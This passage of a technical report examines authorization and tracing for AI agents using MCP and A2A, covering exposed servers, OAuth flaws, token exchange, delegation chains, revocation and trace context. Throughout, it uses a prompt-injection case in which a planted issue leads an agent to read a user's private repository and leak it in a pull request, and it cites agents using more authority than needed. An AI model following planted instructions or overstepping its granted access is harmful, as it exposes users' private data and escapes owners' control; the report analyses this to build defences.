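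### Servers that never ask for a token

A server's operator can skip the whole authorization sequence and still comply with the MCP specification, so a client can't tell from the protocol version whether the server protects its data.

The sequence also excludes servers that run on the user's machine and communicate with the client through standard input and output. These should take their credentials from the environment, typically as a key that the user has pasted into a settings file. Only the client that started such a server can send it messages, so the server doesn't need to authenticate the caller. But a pasted key may never expire, and the service at the other end receives only the key, so it can't identify the application using it.

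The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) criticizes the optional design, noting that the protocol leaves each developer to connect sessions to identities and that many servers don't authenticate callers at all. It also objects that the core specification doesn't require rules for how long tokens last or when they are replaced.

The guidance cites the November 2025 revision, but much of the criticism still applies to the July revision, which still only recommends short-lived access tokens. The July revision does require authorization servers to replace refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials for getting new access tokens, if the client can't store a secret securely.

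Researchers have tried to count the open servers on the internet. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, a 2025 study for the security company Knostic, used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a probe that listed what each server offered without running any tools. Zhou and colleagues searched Shodan and a similar engine, FOFA, then sent an MCP handshake to each of 28,715 candidates.

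| Survey | Servers found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 1,862 | All 119 checked by hand listed their tools without authentication |
| Censys, April 2026 | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool; no figure for authentication |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, 29.00% used fixed tokens or keys |

Zhou and colleagues' results are the most useful because they classify every server found by type of authentication. Two researchers also checked 100 of these servers by hand and found only one that wasn't a real MCP server. However, the 40.55% figure probably doesn't hold for all remote servers. Search engines miss servers inside private networks, and a scan that looks for MCP responses may miss servers that don't respond without a token. The other two surveys have the same problem to a greater degree, since both describe what servers returned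 to an unknown caller. A server that lists its tools openly might also still require a token before running one.

Servers without authentication aren't necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of them, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records that included customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

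Censys found about 90 servers advertising tools with names like `run_command`, but couldn't say how many would run a command for an unknown caller. One server that looked like a company's production system, with API keys, was most likely a decoy to lure attackers.

An open server is most dangerous when it stores credentials for another system. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that require no login but connect to a database or ticket system with a saved key. The other system authenticates the MCP server but not whoever is calling it, so its login doesn't keep out anyone who can reach the MCP server.

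### Servers that use OAuth badly

Asking for a token is only useful if the login process is sound. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth (the same number as in Goldberg's sample, by coincidence) and found at least one confirmed flaw in every one. They recorded the traffic of a real client, then sent altered requests to see which checks the servers left out. The most common flaws were these:

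| Flaw | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| PKCE can be left out or weakened | 81 |
| The approval page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| The return address can be changed after registration | 28 |
| The server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 |

Together, these flaws can let an attacker take over an account. One server, which managed documents and projects, accepted both a changed return address and a login without PKCE. An attacker could send a user an altered login link, receive the authorization code after the user approved, and redeem it without a verifier. The client can't prevent this because the attacker writes the link, so the authorization server has to require PKCE.

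The sample of 119 servers favors those with open registration and leaves out some of the best protected ones, so it doesn't represent all servers with OAuth. The team started with 2,428 servers and kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls.

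The most common flaw is partly inherent in dynamic registration, which exists so that unknown clients can sign up. To exploit it, an attacker still needs a user to click a link and approve. But 72 of the servers didn't show where the approval would go, so even an attentive user would have had little chance of noticing the attack. Moving to metadata documents should help with false registrations, but operators will still have to fix the second and third flaws.

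### What a valid token leaves open

Even a well-run server can give an agent more access than it needs. The NSA's example is the GitHub server, where tools could get read and write access to all of a user's public and private repositories. The same tool reads files in both, so permission to use it doesn't distinguish public repositories from private ones. Sam Morrow's `tools/resolve` proposal addresses this problem for hints, but hints don't limit what a token allows.

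The July revision does permit finer scopes. A server may decide which scopes a call needs after looking at its arguments, so the code host could require an extra one for private repositories:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="private:read"
```

In the attack through the planted issue, the agent would have met this refusal when it first tried to read private data. The client would then have asked Alice to approve access to her private repositories, which might have made her suspicious, since she had only asked about public issues. But if she had approved that access the week before, she would have seen no request, because clients should keep old scopes when they ask for new ones. A token's permissions therefore tend to grow as the agent does more kinds of work.

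Clients can also ask for too much at the start. If the server's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope in the metadata document. The Model Context Protocol project defends this rule by arguing that a general-purpose client can't judge which permissions a particular service needs. The rule works only if developers keep the published list short, and the project calls publishing every possible scope a common mistake.

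Finer scopes don't solve the problem when an agent needs both kinds of repository. If Alice has approved both, all six steps succeed while the agent follows the instructions in the planted issue. SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* describes a server in this position as doing "exactly what it was told by the wrong person". The agent is a confused deputy, but an approval page for new clients can't help, because the attacker uses Alice's own client and never needs a token.

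The NSA also recommends several measures outside the authorization flow. It advises companies to scan their networks for open MCP servers, log each call with the identities involved, and prefer local servers for private data. It also advises them to sign important messages, filter outgoing traffic, and keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data.

A traffic filter would stop the agent from publishing Alice's plans through an unapproved document service. It would probably let the public pull request through, because the code host is an approved destination. Separating the tools is more promising, but one code-host server handles both public and private repositories. A company would have to connect to it twice, giving a token for public repositories to the agent that reads strangers' issues and a token for private repositories to an agent that doesn't read them.

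## Whose authority does an agent carry when it passes work on?

An agent that passes work on usually passes on part of a user's authority, but the token that reaches the tool may not show that anyone else was involved. The Model Context Protocol project's roadmap of August 2026 describes MCP authorization as "built around a person approving access in a browser". This design doesn't suit an agent that runs in the cloud, acts for a user who isn't there, or gives a sub-agent part of its authority. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) describes an MCP extension from November 2025 that lets a program get tokens with its own credentials, but such a token doesn't show whom the program is working for.

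Suppose Alice wants a report on her public repository every Monday at 6 a.m. A planning agent starts the job and asks a summary agent to read the issues, and the summary agent calls the code host's MCP server. The planning agent could give the summary agent Alice's token. The code host would accept it, but the summary agent wouldn't appear in the host's logs and could do everything the token allows.

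### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones et al., 2020) describes a better method. An agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, which can express either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token names only Alice, so the code host can't distinguish the agent from her. A delegation token names both Alice, whose rights are in use, and the summary agent, which is using them.

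To get a delegation token, the summary agent sends the authorization server a request like this one:

```
grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=[token received from the planning agent]
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=[the summary agent's own credential]
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&resource=https://mcp.codehost.example
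&scope=issues:read
```

The subject token shows whose authority the agent wants to use, and the actor token shows who wants to use it. Without an actor token, the server can only issue an impersonation token, so the simplest request gives the least informative result. If the server agrees to delegation, it can issue a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of fields called claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.codehost.example",
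  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://mcp.codehost.example",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796083500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "summary-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim names the current actor, and the `act` claim nested inside it names the previous one. The authority therefore passed from Alice to the planning agent and then to the summary agent, which is now calling the code host's server.

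An agent can also use an exchange to narrow the scope. If it requests read and write access at both the code host and a document service in one request, it is asking for all four combinations. If it only needs to read from one and write to the other, it should make two separate requests. A token can contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party that may become the actor. The authorization server can then refuse a different agent that presents the token.

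The chain is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard requires the code host to base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only, so it can't refuse the call on the grounds that it distrusts the planning agent. The standard also doesn't require a separate signature for each step. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes how a dishonest agent might obtain a token showing a hand-over that never happened, though this write-up is anonymous and asks for independent validation.

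And like any valid token, one with a perfectly accurate chain doesn't show whether a planted issue prompted the call.

### Letting the employer decide

A company may not want each employee to decide which agents can reach its data. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, move the decision to the identity provider, the system through which employees sign in to all their applications. Their method is also called Cross App Access, and it works as follows if Alice uses the planning agent at work:

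1. Alice signs in to the agent's application through her employer's identity provider. The application receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application sends this statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the code host.
3. The identity provider checks the employer's policy and returns a signed grant addressed to the code host's authorization server.
4. The application presents the grant there, along with its own credentials. The authorization server checks both, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

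The grant in step 3 might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://login.codehost.example",
  "client_id": "planning-app",
  "jti": "9e43f81b64a3",
  "iat": 1796083200,
  "exp": 1796084200,
  "scope": "issues:read"
}
```

Alice never sees an approval page from the code host. Auth0, which sells login software, presents this as a cure for "consent fatigue", since administrators approve trusted agents in advance. This arrangement also suits the Monday report, because the application can renew its grants while Alice is asleep. But she loses the chance to notice an odd request. If her employer had already approved access to her private repositories, an agent misled by the planted issue could continue without asking her.

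The grant proves that the employer vouches for Alice and allows this application to act for her at the code host, but it doesn't identify the agent inside the application. A request for the grant may include an actor token, but Parecki and colleagues leave it to later specifications to define how the identity provider should handle one. They also warn against using the client's identity in place of the actor's. If the summary agent needs access to a different company's authorization server, it can't reuse the same grant and may need a new one from an identity provider that company trusts.

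The method also requires the employer's identity provider to issue the grants, and the code host must already trust that provider for sign-in. The client should be able to keep its credentials secret, so the many desktop applications that can't do this should still use the ordinary browser login.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, the MCP extension based on this method, was stable by August 2026, but the method's specification is still an IETF draft. Parecki (2026) announced version 04 in May, with changes suggested by people building it. That version had an expiry date of 22 November, but all IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, so the date alone doesn't mean that work has stopped.

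### Transaction tokens inside one company

Once a call reaches the code host, several internal services may handle it: a gateway, a search service and a database, for example. If the gateway passes Alice's access token to all of them, an attacker who takes over one service can steal it. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose that the gateway exchange it for a token that is valid only inside the company and describes this particular request:

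```json
{
  "aud": "codehost.example",
  "iat": 1796083200,
  "exp": 1796083500,
  "txn": "97053963-771d-49cc",
  "sub": "alice",
  "req_wl": "mcp-gateway.codehost.example",
  "scope": "issues.read",
  "tctx": { "action": "list_issues", "repo": "public-repo" }
}
```

Each service checks the signature, the expiry time and the `aud` claim, which names the company's trust domain (a group of systems under the same security controls). It then passes the token on unchanged. A hijacked search service can't change `public-repo` to `private-repo`, because that would invalidate the signature. It could still replay the token, so the token should expire within minutes.

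A transaction token proves who started the request and what they asked for, as the token service understood it. The unmodified token doesn't record which services handled the call. Each trust domain needs exactly one logical token service, and no one outside the domain may accept its tokens. This makes the tokens fairly easy to introduce, since the code host can use them without changing the agents that call it. But they can't carry a chain from one company to the next by themselves. Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell (2026) have drafted a way to exchange a transaction token for a grant that another company's authorization server can accept.

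This draft is the furthest along of the unfinished IETF documents here. The working group has reached consensus and is scheduled to send it to the IETF's steering group for approval in December 2026.

### Workload identity

All these exchanges depend on the agent having its own credential. A workload is a running instance of a program, and a platform that starts workloads can also issue them credentials. The SPIFFE standard (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each workload a name and a short-lived certificate or signed token to prove it, so nobody has to paste a password into a settings file. The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is working on how workloads in different systems can recognize one another.

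In MCP, SEP-1933 proposes Workload Identity Federation, which would let an agent in the cloud present a credential from its platform to a tool's authorization server, provided the server trusts that platform. The credential identifies the calling program but not Alice, so a delegated call also needs a token exchange. The proposal dates from December 2025 and is now part of the MCP roadmap's work on agent identity. WorkOS's *MCP's 2026 roadmap makes enterprise readiness a top priority*, updated in October 2026, describes the working group for this as still forming.

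The roadmap also includes DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which ties a token to a private key held by the client. Someone who steals the token from a log can't use it without the key. This would help wherever tokens pass through many systems, but it proves only that the caller holds the key, which is still true of a client manipulated by a planted issue.

### Drafts written for agents

The main IETF draft about agents, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), describes how to apply WIMSE and OAuth to agents and adds no new protocol. Kasselman and colleagues work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The WIMSE group adopted the draft, and by September a working-group version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, had replaced it.

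Other drafts try to repair the delegation chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles for keeping a delegation path intact across several exchanges. The profiles differ in how much of the path each recipient sees, because a company may not want to show outsiders which internal agents it uses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent the actor across grants, access tokens and transaction tokens. The extension *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) adds a claim named `agentic_ctx` for information about the chain, and makes the agent the subject of the token when it works independently.

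These last three are proposals that anyone may submit, and the IETF has not endorsed them. The table sets out what each approach proves.

| Approach | What the recipient can verify | Who has to run what | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange with `act` | The user and the current agent | An authorization server that supports delegation | IETF standard since 2020; on the MCP roadmap |
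| Identity assertion grant | The employer allows this client to act for the user | The employer's identity provider, and an authorization server that trusts it | IETF draft; stable MCP extension |
| Transaction tokens | Who made the original request, and its details | One token service in each trust domain | IETF draft, due for submission in December |
| Workload identity | Which program is calling | A platform that issues credentials, and an authorization server that trusts it | SPIFFE in use; SEP-1933 still a proposal |
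| Actor-chain profiles | The path through several agents | Authorization servers that follow the same profile | Individual IETF drafts |

### An MCP call inside an A2A task

In A2A, the operator of a remote agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON document that lists the agent's name, address and skills, and the kinds of login it accepts, such as OAuth or an API key. The calling agent reads the card, obtains a suitable credential outside A2A, and sends that credential in the HTTP headers of its requests. The operator can sign the card, which helps the caller detect a forged one. But the card describes the agent that receives the work, so it can't identify the sender.

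Suppose a different company runs the summary agent, and the planning agent reaches it through A2A. The summary company checks the planning agent's credential and accepts the task. Its agent then has to call the code host through MCP, for which it needs a second token. If it uses the company's own API key, the code host sees only the summary company. If Alice has separately logged in through the summary agent, the code host sees Alice and that agent's client, but has no record that the planning agent assigned the work. **The chain breaks at this second token, although every login along the way succeeded.**

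The summary agent could preserve the chain by exchanging the token it received over A2A, but only if the code host's authorization server accepts that token. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), a draft with another version of the six profiles, mentions both MCP and A2A and points out that the 2020 standard has no common way to preserve and check the path over successive exchanges. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster et al., 2026) uses the same protocol at every boundary between trust domains, and the employer's grant is one application of that protocol. An agent could then carry Alice's identity from A2A to MCP, but it would still need an agreed format for recording the agents in between.

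### Two hundred sub-agents

Suppose the planning agent starts 200 sub-agents, one for each issue, and each runs for twenty seconds. If they all share the planning agent's token, each has its full authority, and the code host can't distinguish their calls. If each gets its own token by exchange, the authorization server must handle 200 requests. Employer grants would require 400 requests, because each sub-agent needs a grant from the identity provider and then an access token.

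Naming the sub-agents is harder than issuing the tokens. A `may_act` claim in Alice's original token can't name a sub-agent that doesn't exist yet. Workload identity doesn't necessarily help either. If the sub-agents all run inside one process, they count as one workload, and the platform will probably give them one name. If the developer starts each in its own container, each can have its own name. So whether the code host can tell them apart would depend on how the developer packaged the software.

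A narrow scope matters more here than a unique name, because a sub-agent whose token covers only public issues can't open a private repository. The parent should therefore request the narrower tokens before it starts the sub-agents, and should not share its own token with them. The `issues:read` scope may still cover all 200 issues, so limiting a sub-agent to one issue requires finer permissions at the code host. OAuth has a format for structured permissions, which the employer's grant can also carry, but the code host has to define and enforce them.

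Training may reduce how often agents overstep. WorkOS cites research from August 2026 in which further training of a small model cut the share of tasks where it used more authority than it needed from 4.56% to 0.79%. That is still about one task in 127, so a job with 200 sub-agents would probably include one or two that overstep. The researchers say that this training doesn't replace permission checks.

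### Withdrawing consent halfway

Alice might change her mind at five past six, after the planning agent has passed the job on and the summary agent has exchanged its token for a new one. Cancelling the first token doesn't normally cancel the second. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens, and they leave it up to each implementation whether revoking one also revokes the other.

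How long the agents keep their access depends on how the authorization servers set expiry times. Suppose that every token lasts five minutes and that each server checks only whether the token it receives has expired. Alice withdraws her consent just after the planning agent gets its token. The summary agent exchanges that token just before it expires, and the code host's gateway waits almost as long before it obtains a transaction token:

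```
planning agent's token    0 to 5 minutes
summary agent's token     5 to 10 minutes
transaction token        10 to 15 minutes
```

Access can therefore continue for nearly fifteen minutes, though it would usually end sooner because agents rarely wait until the last second. It could also continue for much longer. In the examples that Parecki and colleagues give, the employer's grant lasts 1,000 seconds, but the access token obtained with it lasts a day. An access token already issued may therefore keep working until it expires, even if the employer immediately refuses new grants.

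Authorization servers can shorten the delay by preventing a new token from outlasting the old one, which would reduce the fifteen minutes to five. They can also record which tokens came from which, and cancel all the descendants together. Alternatively, the code host can check the token with its authorization server on every call, which is the most dependable option but adds a request each time. These are ordinary engineering decisions within one company, but in a chain across three companies, all three have to cooperate, and MCP doesn't yet specify how.

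It may also be unclear where Alice can withdraw permission. Under the employer's grant, she never approved anything at the code host, so she may have no approval there to cancel. An administrator would have to change the policy. Revoking permission also cannot remove text that the summary agent has already read or undo a pull request it has already opened.

### Do agents need identities of their own?

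NIST has also taken up the question in a draft concept paper. According to Dumbris's *NIST Evaluates MCP for AI Agent Identity Governance*, the draft considers MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE together with two standards for managing accounts and access rules. His summary lists agent identification, key management, least privilege, delegation chains and reliable audit logs as unsolved problems. He infers that no single standard covers them all.

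Some of the gaps Dumbris finds in MCP have narrowed since he wrote. He objects that MCP can't adjust permissions to an individual call, but a server may now demand different scopes depending on the arguments. He also says nothing links a tool call to the request behind it. MCP's trace keys can now provide that link if everyone passes them on. His complaint that MCP has no concept of a delegation chain still holds.

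Dumbris's account also contains the best argument for a new kind of identity. Existing systems are designed for services that keep the same name for a long time, but an agent may exist for a few seconds as one of thousands of identical copies. The program's name doesn't show which copy acted or what task it had.

Kasselman and colleagues take the opposite view, treating agents as workloads and relying on existing standards. Yaron Sheffer strongly supported this approach in a review that Songbo Bu (2026) answered on the WIMSE mailing list. The approach has practical advantages because an agent is a running program, and companies already have systems that issue and replace workload credentials. A separate identity system for agents would also force every tool provider to decide whether each caller is an agent or an ordinary script that calls a model, and the boundary between the two is not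 obvious.

Bu suggests separating the part of the agent that plans in natural language from the part that uses the credentials. If a planted issue confuses the planner, the second part can still enforce a narrower policy. This can work with ordinary workload identities, one for each part, provided the second part doesn't simply carry out whatever the planner requests.

Much of the dispute is about what a tool server would do differently if it knew it was dealing with an agent. The code host needs a program's identity to decide whether the program may connect, and workload credentials already supply that. To investigate a deleted file, it also needs to know which user, task and copy of the agent were involved. These details change far more often than the program's identity, and a token can carry them as extra claims. Workload identity plus a reliable delegation record therefore seems enough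 for most tools. The case for a separate agent identity is stronger when an agent acts for no particular user, because someone still has to be responsible for what it does, and a workload's name may identify only the cloud account that paid for the computer.

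## How can one action be followed across several systems?

Distributed tracing joins the spans (records of single steps) that several systems keep for the same request. A span has a name, a start and end time, and attributes such as the name of a tool. It also has identifiers for itself, the whole trace, and the parent span that started it. Each system sends the trace identifier and its own span's identifier with every request it makes, so the systems don't need a shared database. Anyone who later collects the spans with the same trace identifier can arrange them into a tree.

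### A traceparent value, field by field

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a string called `traceparent` that carries these identifiers. Suppose Alice asks her agent about the open issues in her public repository, and the host sends this value with the call to the code host:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

| Part | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | Version | The version of the format |
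| `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | Trace ID | 16 bytes, normally random, that stay the same throughout the trace |
| `b7ad6b7169203331` | Parent ID | 8 bytes that identify the caller's span and change at every step |
| `01` | Flags | Eight bits, of which only the last is in use; a 1 means that the caller may have recorded its span |

The code host's server creates a span with a new ID and records the ID it received as the parent. Its database query gets a third span:

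| Span | Own ID | Parent ID |
|---|---|---|
| Host calls `list_issues` | `b7ad6b7169203331` | The span for Alice's request |
| Code host handles the call | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | `b7ad6b7169203331` |
| Code host queries its database | `b9c7c989f97918e1` | `00f067aa0ba902b7` |

A second string, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries, where tracing products keep their own identifiers. It lets two companies that use different products take part in the same trace.

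If a request arrives without a valid `traceparent`, the recipient starts a new trace. The action is then recorded in two traces, and neither contains a reference to the other.

### The planted issue as a tree

If the host and the code host both recorded spans during the code-hosting attack, the trace would look roughly like this:

```
Alice's request                           [host]
├── model call                            [host]
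├── tools/call list_issues                [host]
│   └── tools/call list_issues            [code host]
│       └── database query                [code host]
├── model call                            [host]
├── tools/call read_file                  [host]
│   └── tools/call read_file              [code host]
│       └── database query                [code host]
├── model call                            [host]
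└── tools/call create_pull_request        [host]
    └── tools/call create_pull_request    [code host]
        └── database write                [code host]
```

Each tool call appears twice because both sides record it. If the host's span lasts four seconds and the code host's span lasts one, the other three seconds were spent on the network or waiting. A gateway between the two adds another pair of spans. FastMCP, a framework for writing MCP servers, documents this arrangement for its proxies, with the remote server's spans nested under the proxy's.

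The tree shows which step started which, but not which data influenced which decision. All three tool calls are children of Alice's request. No line connects the issue list to the private file, even though the agent opened the file because of an issue in that list.

### Trace context inside the message

Web services normally send `traceparent` as an HTTP header, but MCP servers on the user's own machine communicate through standard input and output, which have no headers. OpenTelemetry's *Baggage API* mentions a way to pass context to a local program through environment variables. This suits a program that does one job and exits, but a local MCP server that ran all day would attach every call to whichever trace was active when it started.

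The connection also does not identify the trace, because the Model Context Protocol lets a client mix unrelated requests on one connection. Two calls that arrive one after the other may therefore belong to different conversations.

SEP-414 therefore puts the trace context in each message's `_meta` field, under the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The last of these holds application data that travels with the request. A call to the code host might contain this:

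```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01",
  "baggage": "isProduction=true"
}
```

Other keys in `_meta` normally need a prefix, such as `com.example/`. The Model Context Protocol project made an exception for these three because the C# kit and other software already used the names without one. If some developers had added a prefix, a server looking for `traceparent` would have missed it and started a new trace. SEP-414 is final, and the July 2026 revision includes it, but clients don't have to send any of the three keys.

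Systems that read only HTTP headers, such as many load balancers and monitoring tools, can't see the values in the message body. SEP-2243 already copies some fields, including the tool's name, into headers so that these systems can read them. SEP-2028 builds on SEP-414 to forward `_meta` values to HTTP headers, which would let these systems join the trace too. Implementers would have to watch for conflicts, because an HTTP library may already have added a `traceparent` header with the ID of its own span.

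The Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects applications such as code editors to agents, has a matching rule. Cole (2025) proposed reserving the same three bare keys in ACP's `_meta` field, because one side might otherwise write `_meta.traceparent` and the other `_meta.otel.traceparent`. The ACP project marked the proposal as completed in June 2026. With the same names in both protocols, a trace that begins in a code editor can continue through the agent to an MCP server.

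A2A requests can travel over HTTP, so agents can send W3C's ordinary trace headers with them. Suppose Alice's planning agent does this when it hands the weekly report to another company's summary agent. To continue the trace, the summary company's software has to copy the trace ID from the header into the `_meta` field of the summary agent's call to the code host. This would work even if the summary agent used its own company's API key, which hides Alice and the planning agent from the code host's access checks. A2A also gives each task an ID, which both companies can look up in their logs if the trace breaks.

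### Shared names for spans

A common trace ID is enough to collect the spans, but searching them is tedious if every company uses different names. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP specify both span names and attributes. According to the monitoring company Elastic, a span's name consists of the MCP method and its target, as in `tools/call list_issues`. The main attributes for that call would be:

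| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| `mcp.method.name` | `tools/call` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `list_issues` |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` |
| `mcp.protocol.version` | `2026-07-28` |
| `jsonrpc.request.id` | `1` |
| `error.type` | The kind of error, if the call fails |

Related conventions cover model calls, with attributes for the model's name and the number of tokens used. Others cover the agent itself. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that older conventions had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent.

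All of these conventions still have the status "Development", so the names they define may change. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, software that follows version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep the old names by default and let users opt in to the new ones. Two programs can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different names for the same thing.

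The `mcp.session.id` attribute is also out of date, because it records a session identifier and MCP's July revision removed protocol sessions. The Go package described in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) can instead group calls by reading a conversation ID from the baggage and attaching it to every MCP span.

### Which software kits create spans?

Most developers will get tracing only if the kit they build on supports it. A kit can create spans itself, or pass the three values through and leave the rest to the developer.

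| MCP kit | Support for tracing |
|---|---|
| C# | Creates spans |
| Python, version 2 | Creates client and server spans |
| Python, version 1 | Needs an add-on |
| TypeScript | Passes the values through; an add-on creates spans |
| Ruby | Passes the values through |

*Align telemetry with OpenTelemetry MCP semantic conventions* (GitHub's coding agent Copilot, 2026) updated the C# kit's span names and attributes, and the maintainers merged the change in January. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) gave the Python kit a span on each side of a call and the code that carries the trace context between them. The kit creates these spans automatically, but it records nothing until the user sets up OpenTelemetry.

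Tracing was harder to add to the Python kit's first version. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, can attach trace context to outgoing calls through a public option, but on the server side it has to patch the kit's private code to read that context.

Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* tells Ruby developers to connect the trace context values to their tracing system themselves. According to the notes on the code change *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, the TypeScript kit takes the same approach, which avoids making every user install OpenTelemetry. But a server can then accept a valid `traceparent` and do nothing with it, so a client can't assume the server has joined the trace.

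Even kits that create spans don't yet use the same names for spans and attributes. In Kludex's change, the client's span is `MCP send tools/call list_issues` and the server's is `MCP handle tools/call list_issues`, while OpenTelemetry's convention uses `tools/call list_issues` for both. FastMCP has used attributes from the general conventions for remote procedure calls, such as `rpc.method`, and a search for `mcp.method.name` would miss any span that had only those. The spans still link into one tree, because only their descriptions vary and the format of `traceparent` is a finished W3C standard.

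### What is missing from the tree

A server that doesn't take part in tracing appears only in the host's own span. If Alice's agent sends a page to a document service that doesn't take part, the trace shows when the call began, how long it took and whether it failed, but not whether the service stored the page, emailed it to someone or passed it to a third company.

Sampling leaves further gaps. A busy system may keep only one trace in a hundred to save resources. If the host and the code host chose independently at that rate, only one call in 10,000 would appear in both sets of records. The sampled flag is meant to prevent this by showing the code host which traces the host is likely to keep. But W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, because the caller may be buggy or malicious, or the recipient may be too busy to record as much.

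A host can also wait until a task ends and keep only the traces with errors or long delays. This would probably miss the leak, because every call succeeded and none needed to be slow. When a host delays the decision, W3C's default is to send the flag as 0, so the code host may not have recorded its part of the trace either. For agents, it would make more sense to keep every trace in which the agent read untrusted text and then called a tool that sends data out. The host would need taint labels to recognize these traces before deciding what to discard.

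Operators also have good reasons not to accept an unknown caller's trace context as is. W3C warns that a hostile caller could set the sampled flag on every request and run up the operator's tracing bill, or reuse trace IDs until the monitoring data is useless. It suggests treating authenticated callers differently from unauthenticated ones. `traceparent` has no signature, so a matching trace ID alone can't show that a company hasn't altered its records.

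Even a complete trace doesn't explain why the model chose a particular tool call. The span for a model call normally records which model ran and how many tokens it used. A developer can also record the model's written reasoning, if the provider supplies it, but that text may not reflect what caused the choice.

Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint looks for such influence after a run, so it could supply the missing connection between the issue list and the private file. But it needs the text of the issue and of the later calls, and a trace recorded with OpenTelemetry's default settings doesn't contain enough of that text.

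### Useful detail and privacy

The monitoring company OpenObserve explains that OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of prompts and responses unless a developer turns it on, because that text often contains personal data. Without it, the trace of the leak might show only that the agent listed issues, read a file and opened a pull request. An agent that had read a public README and then opened a harmless pull request would leave the same trace.

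Recording the arguments and results would show the difference, but it would also copy Alice's salary into a monitoring system, which may belong to yet another company. It would also copy the planted issue, so an agent that later read the traces to look for bugs might follow the issue's instructions.

A reasonable compromise is to record each repository's ID and whether it is private, and leave out the text. This is enough to distinguish the leak from the harmless pull request. Developers would still need to choose the attributes carefully, since names can be revealing too. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page gives `postgres://database/customers/schema` as an example value for `mcp.resource.uri`. Anyone who read a trace containing that value would learn that the company has a customer database.

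If the host sends the same trace ID to the code host and the document service, the two companies can also work out that both calls belong to one task. W3C calls such concerns "theoretical rather than practical", but MCP's architecture is supposed to keep servers from learning about each other. A host can avoid the problem by starting a new trace for each outside company and keeping its own list of which traces belong together. The companies could then join their records only with the host's help.

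Baggage is the greater risk, because it can contain anything and each system that receives it should forward it to every system it calls. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) gives this example:

```
baggage: userId=alice,serverNode=DF%2028,isProduction=false
```

Baggage is useful for the same reason. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, proposes using it to carry the ID of the user who delegated authority. Every service inside the company could then record that a call was made on Alice's behalf, even if it never received her token. But if the agent's software sent the same baggage to a weather server, the weather company would receive Alice's ID and might forward it to its own suppliers.

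Reviewers at the W3C raised this while baggage was still a draft. Beeman (2021) worried about creating a channel for metadata that users can't control. An earlier draft required systems to keep baggage within "defined trust boundaries", but Appelquist (2021) pointed out that the draft never defined the term. Kanzhelev, one of the editors, replied that such boundaries differ too much between applications for a general specification to define them. The 2024 version advises application owners to keep confidential information out of baggage, or to remove the baggage from requests that cross a trust boundary.

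In MCP, the boundary usually lies between the host and each server run by a different company. The safest default would be for the client to remove all baggage from calls to those servers, except for keys the two companies have agreed on. If each developer had to remove the private entries, someone would eventually forget.

### Could a taint label travel in baggage?

A host could already put a label on a request by adding two entries to the baggage:

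```
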